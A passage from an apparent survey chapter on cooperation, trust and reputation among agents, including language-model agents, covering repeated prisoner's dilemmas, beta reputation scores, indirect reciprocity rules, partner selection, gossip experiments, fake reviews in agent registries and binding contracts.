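*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that such betrayers need no unusual motives, because an ordinary selfish player can do best by building trust and defecting near the end. The game has a known number of rounds, so two players who are certain of each other's selfishness defect throughout. The paper changes one assumption by having player B think there is a small probability q that player A, who is in fact selfish, can only play tit-for-tat.

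With the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, it helps to count from the 1 per round that mutual defection brings. If A defects while B is cooperating, B learns that A is selfish and both defect from then on, so A gains at most 5 − 1 = 4. If A copies tit-for-tat instead, B has a reason to keep cooperating. With n rounds left, B can cooperate until A defects and then stop, which earns 2 per round if A really plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 otherwise. B can therefore expect at least 2qn − 1. A player that uses tit-for-tat always finishes within 5 points of its partner, so A shares in these gains. Taking the worst case at every step, A expects at least 2q(n − 2) − 8 from cooperating now, and this is more than 4 when

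n > 2 + 6/q.

If q is 20 per cent, a selfish A is certain to copy tit-for-tat while more than 32 rounds remain. If q is 5 per cent, it is certain to do so while more than 122 remain. Both kinds of A behave identically during this time, so B can't tell them apart and its estimate stays at q. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose. In one example, where A is certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one. The limit on the number of rounds with any defection doesn't depend on the length of the game, so making the game longer adds mostly cooperative rounds.

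Even when B knows that A is selfish, A still copies tit-for-tat if A isn't sure that B knows. B pretends to be fooled because both earn more that way.

Whether the players can sustain cooperation depends on what they are unsure about. When each player thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation, cooperating until the last few rounds is an equilibrium, but so is constant defection. When only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both defect throughout. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from shared knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

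In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in experiments and found that it predicted people's behavior fairly well. Fraudsters also use the tactic. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other.

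### Errors, forgiveness and testing

A defection can mislead an agent as much as cooperation can, because an accidental defection looks the same as a deliberate one. Suppose 80 per cent of partners play tit-for-tat but defect by accident in one round out of twenty, and 20 per cent choose at random. After one defection, the probability that the partner is choosing at random rises from 20 to 71 per cent. If the partner cooperates in the next three rounds, the probability falls back to 27 per cent. But the agent has to keep cooperating to find out whether the defection was an accident, since a tit-for-tat partner would answer retaliation with another defection.

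Against a random partner, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 in the next round and defecting earns 3, so forgiving the defection loses 1.5. Against a tit-for-tat partner that defected by mistake, forgiving earns 3 per round and alternating retaliation earns an average of 2.5, so forgiving gains 0.5 in every remaining round. With a 71 per cent chance that the partner is random, and ignoring further accidents, forgiving once is worthwhile only if at least eight rounds remain.

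The agent could instead defect on purpose to see how the partner reacts. This is the only way to tell an unconditional cooperator from a reciprocator from their moves, and how much the agent loses depends on the partner's strategy. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, a loss of 1. If the partner punishes permanently and 20 rounds remain, the agent gets 24 instead of 60. In the game of Kreps and colleagues, a single defection by A ends cooperation for good.

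The partner also has to work out whether a defection is a test or retaliation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and found that defections by Mistral Large spiked in round 2. They suggest that the model was either retaliating for a defection in round 1 or testing its partner. If researchers with the complete record can't tell which it was, a partner in the middle of the game probably can't either.

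### Counting kept and broken promises

A simple way to turn a partner's record into a prediction is to count. Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system, named after a probability distribution from statistics, sets

trust = (kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2).

A partner's trust score estimates the probability that it will keep its next promise. The score is the number of promises it has kept plus 1, divided by the number it has made plus 2. A partner with no record starts at 1/2, and one that has kept seven promises and broken one scores 8/10. The added 1 and 2 stop the score from jumping to 0 or 1 after a single deal.

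A partner's behavior can change, so the system can also give older results less weight. Before adding each new result, it multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor, such as 0.9. The table shows how the prediction changes for a partner that keeps ten promises and then starts breaking them.

| Record | Trust without forgetting | Trust with a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No dealings yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
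| Ten kept | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Ten kept, then one broken | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Ten kept, then three broken | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ten kept, then five broken | 0.65 | 0.49 |

To act on the trust score, an agent has to compare it with the payoffs. In the earlier example of a seller who ships before being paid, a completed sale is worth 3 to the seller, an unpaid delivery 0 and no sale 1. The expected payoff from shipping is three times the trust score, so shipping is worthwhile if the score is above 1/3. A seller who followed this rule would stop shipping only after nine unpaid deliveries in a row if the score uses forgetting, or 21 if it doesn't.

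The formula reacts this slowly because it assumes that a partner keeps its promises with a fixed probability, which ElSalamouny (2009) describes as a static model. A partner that cooperates at low stakes and defects at high ones doesn't fit that assumption. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving valuable transactions more weight. If ten small sales count as much as one large one, they raise trust to only 0.67 instead of 0.92. This makes the seller more cautious about the first large sale, but the score still contains no information about how the partner will behave in that sale.

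### Inferring a partner's values and strategy

Counting a partner's good acts gives them all equal weight, whether or not the partner sacrificed anything. In 2025, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed the Bayesian Reciprocator, a strategy that infers how much a partner values the welfare of others. If a partner gives up 1 point so that the agent gets 4, it must value the agent's points at least a quarter as much as its own. If the same choice had earned the partner the most points, the agent would have learned nothing about the partner's values from it.

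The Bayesian Reciprocator cares about its partner's payoff only to the extent that it believes the partner cares about others in the same conditional way. In a simplified version, b is both the strength of that belief and the weight on the partner's payoff. If the agent expects the partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3b and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates when b is above 2/3. In evolutionary simulations, where successful strategies spread, the Bayesian Reciprocator beat fixed rules such as tit-for-tat and sustained cooperation under a wider range of conditions, including more noise. It can apply what it learns in one game to another because it estimates the partner's values rather than how often the partner makes a particular move. But a selfish partner can make small sacrifices to look generous.

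In Bayesian tit-for-tat, from *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023), the player estimates its partner's probabilities of cooperating and adopts them as its own for the next round. A generous variant defects less often than those estimates imply, and a more selfish variant cooperates less often than they imply.

Huynh and colleagues instead trained classifiers to recognize a partner's strategy. They generated sequences of moves from four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, win-stay-lose-shift and tit-for-tat. The best classifier, a neural network that reads the moves in order, identified the right strategy about 94 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of moves were changed at random.

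The researchers then applied the classifier to games between language models and kept only the results in which it was at least 90 per cent confident. Llama 3.1 405B most often resembled win-stay, lose-shift (46.5 per cent of cases), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was split mainly between always cooperating and win-stay, lose-shift. GPT-4o resembled constant defection in only 10.2 per cent of cases. Newer models have since replaced all three. Short games can be ambiguous even when the classifier is confident. If both players cooperate for ten rounds, their moves fit all four strategies except constant defection, so the researchers had to add rules that assign several labels to such sequences.

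The classifier also has no category for a partner whose strategy depends on the stakes. When Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff by the same number, which doesn't change the best strategy, GPT-4o defected more at low stakes and Mistral Large defected more at high stakes. Anyone who judged Mistral Large by its low-stakes games would therefore overestimate how much it cooperates at high stakes.

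### Simulating the partner before acting

A prediction is most useful when the agent can compare the likely results of several actions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had a language model do this in repeated negotiations without any further training. At each turn:

1. A second model reads the transcripts of earlier negotiations, summarizes how the partner behaves and learns to imitate it.
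2. The agent thinks of five different strategies and writes a possible message and offer for each.
3. For each of the five, the two models play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the message that led to the highest simulated reward.

The researchers tested simulation in two games, haggling over a price and swapping resources that the two sides valued differently. Simply showing a model the record of past negotiations had rarely helped. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash haggled 20 times, their results mostly stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 all earned more with simulation than without it, in both games and both roles. Reasoning for longer without simulating lowered the Claude and Qwen models' rewards in half of the cases.

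The imitator's errors add up over a negotiation. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the imitator's probabilities are off by at most 0.05 at each of the partner's five remaining turns, the agent can misestimate an action's value by up to 0.25.

The method is better suited to bargaining than to predicting betrayal. It imitates the partner's average past behavior, so a partner that has always kept its agreements will keep them in the simulation. The imitator is also instructed to predict the outcome that favors the agent when it is uncertain. This encourages an agent to try ambitious offers when the worst result is a lost deal, but would be dangerous if the partner could take the goods without paying. Partners could not do this in these experiments because accepted deals took effect automatically.

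### Knowing whom to distrust without acting on it

Accurate predictions help an agent only if it acts on them. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a group negotiation with a saboteur. Five parties negotiated over a project with five issues, each with four options. They took turns proposing a complete deal, and a deal passed if four of the five accepted it, counting the proposer. If no deal passed within 15 rounds, each party got its no-deal payoff.

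One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail and had to hide this behind a plausible public position. The other four wanted a deal, and every game had at least seven possible deals that all four could accept. Some of the honest parties were hard bargainers who held out for more than their minimum until they believed the others would concede no further. The same five parties played 20 games, and the researchers ran each series ten times. Only the trust scores carried over from one game to the next.

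After each game, the agents updated their scores in one of three ways. In the beta method, the model counted each party's good and bad acts, such as accepting an offer that met its stated demands or inventing a new objection after the others had met the old one. A program then applied the formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the rubric method, the model calculated five fixed measures, including how often a party's vote had blocked a deal that would otherwise have passed. In the free-form method, the model chose its own criteria.

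Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning already reached agreement in more than 94 per cent of games, and models without reasoning often accepted deals worth less to them than no deal. The table shows how often honest agents trusted the saboteur less than anyone else in the main setting, which had two hard bargainers. An agent guessing at random would single out the saboteur 25 per cent of the time.

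| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 90–95% | 90–95% |
| Rubric | 74–77% | 96–97% |
| Free-form | 98% | 75–89% |

By the fifth game, the figure was at least 82.5 per cent with every method. The beta method was the safest choice for an untested model, but it worked mostly by raising trust in the honest parties, to 0.75–0.80. The saboteur's trust score stayed at 0.42–0.51, about where a stranger starts, because the agents reported few bad acts by it. The saboteur could therefore be identified only by comparison with parties that had good records.

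The researchers then compared games without trust scores, games in which agents saw their scores, and games in which agents also had instructions for using them. For the beta method, the table shows the percentage of games that ended in agreement.

| Model and group | No scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
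| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5 | 68.5 |

Scores alone did not increase agreement by a statistically reliable amount with any method. With scores and instructions together, agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points for Grok and up to 16 for Gemini, whose largest gain came with the free-form method. The instructions alone did not produce these gains, since agreement usually fell slightly when every score stayed at 0.5 and did not change reliably when the scores were random.

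Most failures happened because agents missed that a single honest party holding out for more could block a deal. A deal survives only one rejection, and the saboteur supplies it. In up to 48 per cent of Grok's failed games and about 90 per cent of Gemini's, one honest party blocked a deal that every honest party could have accepted. The party holding out had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized that its own vote was therefore decisive in only 0.8 per cent of cases. Agents had instructions to count a distrusted party's vote as lost and to settle with those they trusted, but Gemini disregarded its trust scores in most of its deciding votes.

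Sarker and colleagues measure the lost agreements with the trust-agreement gap, which is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores, under any instructions for using them, minus its actual rate. Nobody can try all possible instructions, but if some instructions raise the agreement rate, the gap is at least as large as the increase. In the group with one hard bargainer, the researchers gave Grok the instructions along with the beta scores it had formed without them. Agreement rose from 35.5 to 66 per cent, so better use of the same scores prevented almost half of the failures.

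### Judging partners by what they deliver

Sarker and colleagues' games ended with a vote, and the agents never had to carry out a deal. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates what happens after a deal is made. Six fictional countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade over five years. A program checks the signed terms, calculates how much each exporter can deliver, and updates each country's economy. The TACTIC agent keeps a profile of every other country, including a trust score based on whether that country signs what it has negotiated, whether it changes its demands, and whether it delivers.

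Basing trust on whether a partner delivers makes it harder to gain trust by talking. In the main comparison, a simple prompted agent reached agreement in 75 per cent of cases but scored only 57.1 out of 100 for the health of its economy, while TACTIC scored 68.8. Over 20 successive games, TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that forgot everything between games reached 65.2. TACTIC carried over its memory of past deals and its strategy as well as the profiles, so the gain cannot be attributed to the profiles alone. Every language-model agent ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model.

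The trust score doesn't distinguish between a partner that can't deliver and one that chooses not to. Suppose an exporter can ship 100 units and has signed contracts for 90 and 60, with equal priority. The simulation delivers 60 and 40, and both customers lower their trust even if the exporter meant to fulfil both contracts. One of the simulated crises halves an energy exporter's capacity, which would make an honest country look unreliable to all its customers. The lower score is a reasonable forecast of deliveries, but it doesn't justify punishing the exporter, because punishment can't increase its capacity.

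### Partners that know they are being assessed

Sarker and colleagues warned their saboteur in its instructions that a party known for blocking deals would lose influence, and advised it to vote with the majority when its vote wouldn't change the result. The honest agents still identified it easily, but it was trying to stop every deal from the first game on, so it couldn't build a good record without giving up its goal. A selfish partner of the kind Kreps and colleagues describe can wait to defect, as Kramár and colleagues' tuned deviator did in Diplomacy, where it kept more than 99 per cent of its agreements. None of the experiments with language models in this section included a partner trained to evade the method assessing it, so they cannot show how well these methods would detect one.

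Hazard and Singh (2009) proposed a more demanding test, which measures how a reputation system responds to a strategic agent that maximizes its own payoff. The beta formula does poorly on such a test if the seller ships whenever trust is above 1/3. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a buyer who knows this rule can keep its trust score near 1/3 in the long run by paying for only about three deliveries in ten. The buyer then averages about 4.4 per delivery instead of the 3 it would get by always paying. The seller averages 0.9, less than the 1 it would get by not trading.

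The seller could require a score of 0.85, which would force the buyer to pay about 92 per cent of the time. But every new buyer starts at 0.5, so even honest buyers could never make a first purchase.

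## Reputation and the choice of partners

An agent has no records of its own about a stranger. Tit-for-tat also requires two agents to meet again, and in a large market most pairs never do. Indirect reciprocity doesn't require repeat meetings. An agent helps those known to have helped others, and it expects third parties who hear about its help to help it in return.

### When a reputation is worth having

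The biologist Martin Nowak summarized the requirement in one inequality. In the donation game, helping costs the helper c and gives the partner b. Suppose that in each encounter both agents can help, and that everyone helps unless they know their partner to be a defector. Let q be the chance that an agent knows its partner's reputation. A cooperator earns b − c per encounter. A defector earns b from a partner that hasn't heard about it, which happens with probability 1 − q, and otherwise earns nothing. Cooperating pays better if

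b − c > (1 − q)b, and so q > c/b.

If b is 3 and c is 1, cooperation earns more than defection only when q, the probability that an agent knows its partner's reputation, is above 1/3. A cooperator earns 2, while a defector earns 1.5 at q = 1/2 and 2.25 at q = 1/4.

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* generalizes the same model to any prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the condition is 3 > 5(1 − q) + q, or q > 1/2. Permanent punishment has the same threshold for δ, because q and δ are both the chance that a defection has consequences. Geng and colleagues found that cooperating only with reputable partners is stable for their learning agents if γq > c/b, where γ is the discount factor. When c/b is 0.33, a γ of 0.9 raises the required q from 0.33 to 0.37.

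The inequality assumes that everyone else already acts on reputations. If nobody does, a good reputation brings no benefit, and defecting is again the best choice.

### Who deserves a bad reputation

It also assumes that reputations correctly identify the defectors, which depends on the rule for judging conduct. Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, with b = 3 and c = 1, and only one agent in each encounter can help. C has a bad reputation because it refused to help a reputable agent. B meets C and refuses to help. Then A, who helps only reputable agents, meets B.

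Under image scoring, the simplest rule, helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one, whoever the partner was. If B punishes C for defecting by refusing to help, B gets a bad reputation, and A then refuses to help B. B saves 1 by not helping C but loses the 3 that A's help would have provided. A also gets a bad reputation for refusing to help B. B would have done better to help C, but if everyone does that, C can go on defecting and still receive help.

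Under simple standing, refusing to help is bad only if the partner had a good reputation. B therefore keeps its good reputation after refusing to help C, and A helps B, so B loses nothing by punishing C. The table shows how an agent's choice is rated under four common rules.

| Rule | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
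| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable despite occasional errors and found eight, now called the leading eight. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists what the eight rules share. Reputable agents help each other and stay reputable, and any agent that refuses to help a reputable partner becomes bad. A reputable agent may refuse to help a bad one without penalty, and a bad agent can recover by helping a reputable one. The rules differ on three yes-or-no questions: whether a reputable agent that helps a bad one stays reputable, whether a bad agent becomes reputable by helping another bad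 agent, and whether it becomes reputable by refusing to. The eight include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning.

Glynatsi and colleagues also worked out what a good reputation is worth. In their model an agent is equally likely to be the helper or the recipient in each round, so on average it is a recipient once between two turns as helper. Under the four rules in the table, each turn as helper replaces the old reputation with a new one. If everyone helps only reputable partners, a good reputation therefore brings in b, once. When observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ, helping a reputable partner pays if

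(1 − 2μ)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, simple standing and stern judging tolerate errors in up to a third of judgments. Image scoring fails at any error rate. It rewards helping a bad partner as much as helping a good one, so whenever helping a good partner benefits the helper, helping a bad one does too, and no selfish agent has a reason to punish. Geng and colleagues' learners avoided this problem only because the researchers made them always refuse bad partners.

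### Learning to use reputations

A good reputation rule doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to use it. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) imposed stern judging on ten value-based learners, which met in random pairs 200 times in each of 10,000 episodes. Each agent in a pair could give up 1 point to help the other. When help was worth 5 points, the learners cooperated hardly more than under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation. Models in which agents copy successful neighbors predict about 70 per cent cooperation in the same situation. Even when help was worth 10 points, the learners' cooperation reached only about 40 per cent.

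The learners faced two coordination problems. First, they had to agree on what the labels meant. They saw "good" and "bad" only as 1 and 0, and a population that helps only the 0s can cooperate as well as one that helps only the 1s. Second, if they also assigned the labels themselves, they had to agree on how to do it. Early in training nobody responds to labels, so each agent learns that defecting earns more reward, and after that the labels carry no useful information.

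Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies in a setting where receiving help was worth 5. First, they seeded the population with fixed agents that help only partners labelled 1. When these agents made up 20 per cent of the population, the rest reliably learned the same strategy. Second, they added to each agent's reward the payoff it would get from playing against itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75 per cent, because the learners sometimes favored different labels. When they combined the remedies, 5 per cent of seeded agents were enough for 90 per cent cooperation.

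When the agents also had to learn to judge, seeding half the population produced only 30 per cent cooperation among the learners. Adding the self-play reward raised this to 80 per cent. In about three-quarters of cases the agents settled on image scoring, the rule that is unstable in theory. It is also the easiest rule to learn, since an observer needs to look only at the action.

Geng and colleagues report more success. Their learners moved from constant defection to each of the leading eight strategies. The two results show that the outcome depends on the details of how agents learn as well as on the rule.

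### Reputation and fairness

A rule can also produce cooperation that leaves some agents out. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided a population into a majority of 90 per cent and a minority of 10 per cent. Agents could treat their own group differently from the other, and the rule that judged them could make the same distinction. They checked all 65,536 combinations of a rule and a strategy for each group, with b = 5 and c = 1, and measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

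If the majority always defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members. Only one in ten of a minority agent's encounters is with its own group, so a good reputation within the group is worth about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, less than what the agent gives up by helping. Majority members mostly meet each other, so they can sustain cooperation among themselves. Some biased rules therefore support a stable state in which majority members help only each other and the minority always defects.

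The rules that achieved the most cooperation and fairness used simple standing or stern judging to judge behavior within and between groups. Smit and Santos then trained 50 value-based learners, 45 of them in the majority group, for 250,000 interactions. Even with the benefit of cooperation, b, raised to 10, several rules that were fair and cooperative in theory did worse with these learners. Stern judging and its close variants did almost as well as in theory, but at lower benefits they too needed some agents that started out cooperative.

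### Refusing a partner

So far, agents have been matched at random. When they can choose their partners, they can punish a defector by leaving, and they lose little by doing so. With the usual payoffs, an agent that stays with a defector and retaliates earns 1, while an agent that leaves for a cooperator earns 3. The sanctioning agents in Diplomacy, by contrast, reduced their own chance of winning when they punished.

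Partner choice can work without reputations. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyzes a rule called out-for-tat, which keeps cooperating pairs together and splits up any pair with a defector. Suppose 50 agents always cooperate, 50 always defect, and those without a lasting partner pair up at random each round.

| Round | Cooperators among agents seeking a partner | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff |
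|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

No agent in this example retaliates. Cooperators find each other and leave the pool, so defectors increasingly meet other defectors and earn less by the third round. A steady supply of new cooperators would undo this, because a defector could exploit one and move on to the next.

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let selfish value-based learners choose partners after seeing everyone's last move. The payoffs were the usual ones, except that a lone defector got 4. Agents that were paired randomly learned to defect. When agents could choose their partners, they also learned to defect at first, then used the information about past moves to find and exploit cooperators. They learned to retaliate only after about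 5,000 episodes, and after about 15,000 most played something like tit-for-tat.

Those agents saw everything, whereas Leung, Turrini and colleagues tested how little agents could see and still cooperate in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (AAAI 2026). Thirty learners played the same game, and each remembered only the last move it had seen each of the others make. When agents saw only their own games, exploitation became the most common outcome. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent when only the chooser learned from each pairing, and rose to just over 40 per cent when the chosen agent learned too.

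The researchers then added one randomly chosen observer to each game and called this version the Observer Model. After about 17,000 episodes, more than 90 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation, averaged over 20 simulations. Agents that relied on their own experience chose only 1.5 different partners per episode on average, so they had no alternative when a partner changed its behavior. With observers, agents chose 4.26 different partners. In a population of 50, the rate of mutual cooperation fell to about 85 per cent, and adding a second observer to each game raised it above 90 again.

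An observer in this model can't tell punishment from exploitation, which is the weakness of image scoring. Cooperation survived anyway, probably because agents that avoid defectors seldom have to punish them. In both experiments a chosen agent could not refuse to play, and in this respect the test was harsher than most markets. A known defector could still pick a cooperator, whose only defense was to defect.

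### Language models as judges and gossips

Language models don't have to learn what "good" means, but they disagree about whom to call good. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people in 43,200 short stories. Nearly all the models approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing to. When the other person had a bad reputation, most models' judgments fell between image scoring and simple standing, with newer and larger models generally closer to simple standing.

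The researchers then simulated 100 people who adapted their behavior while all judging by the same rule, with b five times c. When everyone shared the same opinion of each person, a measure of average cooperation reached 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image scoring and 0.24 under shunning. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging, and its judgments produced the most cooperation.

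When people instead formed private opinions, its judgments produced almost no cooperation. Under stern judging, if A thinks C is bad and B thinks C is good, A will judge B to be bad for helping C, so one disagreement leads to another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, did moderately well with both public and private reputations. The models Pires and colleagues told to maximize cooperation moved towards image scoring, which is a poor choice if reputations are public but a sensible one if they are private.

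Other researchers have let models act on reputations themselves. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, in which 20 copies of GPT-4o mini describe and score one another, gossip, and decide whom to stay connected to. In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, they cooperated 93 per cent of the time by the end, compared with 9 per cent without RepuNet. Removing gossip alone lowered the figure to 90 per cent, while removing reputations alone lowered it to 46. Gossip may have added little because about 90 per cent of it was positive in the scenario where the researchers measured this. With only 20 agents, each may also have learned nearly enough about the others from direct experience. The researchers had described some of the agents as caring about the common good, so the result doesn't show that reputation works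 among purely selfish ones.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested that with a donation game in which every agent was told to pursue its own interest and no pair met twice. After each encounter, the recipient could post a public message about the other agent. The table shows how often agents helped in a game with no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
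| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

In games with a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as theory predicts for selfish players. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the models which number meant good. The small learners faced the same labelling problem, which ordinary language largely solves. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and the runs were short, with each agent deciding four times whether to help. Reputation also does not always work so well, since Tewolde and colleagues found that it helped language models less than the other mechanisms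 they compared.

### False reports and disposable identities

Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars because they checked reports against their own experience. This defense works only if honest agents outnumber the liars, which an open market can't guarantee because one operator can register as many agents as it likes.

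Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured how common fake reviews are in ERC-8004, a public system for recording AI agents' identities and reputations on blockchains. By May 2026, a few months after its launch, the system had more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains. The researchers flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as fake identities working together. Once their reviews were discarded, 16 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum had no valid reviews, compared with 78 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 87 per cent on Base. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

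The system stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using another account, and reviewers don't have to prove that they dealt with the agent. On each blockchain, at most 15 per cent of the registered agents had a valid registration file and a working service, so these figures come from a young market in which few agents do real business.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a verified person or organization so that a reputation system can ignore endorsements that all come from one owner. Checking that each account belongs to a different human wouldn't be enough because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, anyone can duplicate an agent at almost no cost.

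A defector can also escape its record if agents can easily change identities. With the usual payoffs, an agent that defects and returns under a new name each round gets 5 every time if others cooperate with newcomers. In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that cooperation can survive if newcomers must accept bad treatment at first. Suppose a newcomer has to cooperate for one round while its established partner defects. An agent that defects and then changes its name gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so doing this is not worthwhile if δ is above 2/3. But every honest newcomer also gets 0 instead of 3 in its first round. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional errors, no other arrangement can do much better while agents can change names freely.

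A good reputation can make cheating more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation attracts business. A seller trusted with ten orders at once can take ten payments and disappear, whereas a beginner can take only one. Whether the trusted seller does this depends on how quickly it could rebuild its reputation under a new name. Gatta and colleagues consider requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats, but this also makes honest business more expensive and can reduce the agent's effort.

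The model behind an agent may change while the agent's name stays the same. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among its threats an operator that swaps in a different model under a registered identity. An ordinary update can have a similar effect. Pires and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged conduct by very different rules, as did successive Llama models, so one version's record may be a poor guide to how the next will behave. Tying the record to the model version would make it a better predictor, but the operator is the one that can be penalized for misconduct, and it could escape a bad record by switching models. Tying the record to the operator keeps the penalty in place but combines the records of agents that behave differently. ERC-8004 ties the record to a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation that a different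 agent earned.

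## Contracts and mediators that make agreements binding

A reputation that its owner can sell or abandon is weak protection against defection. Contracts and mediators can protect an agent even in a single encounter with a stranger, because they change what each player gets from defecting in that encounter.

### Both devices on the payoff table

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a lone defector must pay its partner 3. The payoff table becomes:

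| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A cooperator now gets 3 whatever its partner does, and a defector gets 2 or 1, so cooperation is the dominant action. Any payment above 2 has this effect.

Paying the victim removes both the temptation to defect and the fear of being exploited. If the defector paid the 3 to a court instead, exploiting a cooperator would still be unprofitable, but a cooperator that met a defector would get 0. Each agent would then cooperate only if it expected its partner to cooperate too, as in a stag hunt.

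A mediator needs no payments. It publishes a rule and then acts for any player that delegates its move. Suppose the rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

| A's choice | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

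Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better when B delegates too. But if A expects B to defect, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A mediator that only recommended actions would not help, since A could still gain by defecting against its advice.

### Formal contracts in reinforcement learning

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, added a negotiation stage to Markov games:

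1. One agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for moving reward between the agents depending on the state and their actions. Whatever one agent pays, others receive.
2. The other agents accept or reject it.
3. If all accept, the environment makes the payments automatically during play. Otherwise the agents play the original game.

They proved that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough and the agents observe the full state, every equilibrium of the enlarged game that doesn't rest on empty threats yields the highest possible total reward. This is a much stronger guarantee than repetition offers, since the folk theorem allows either mutual defection or cooperation to be an equilibrium.

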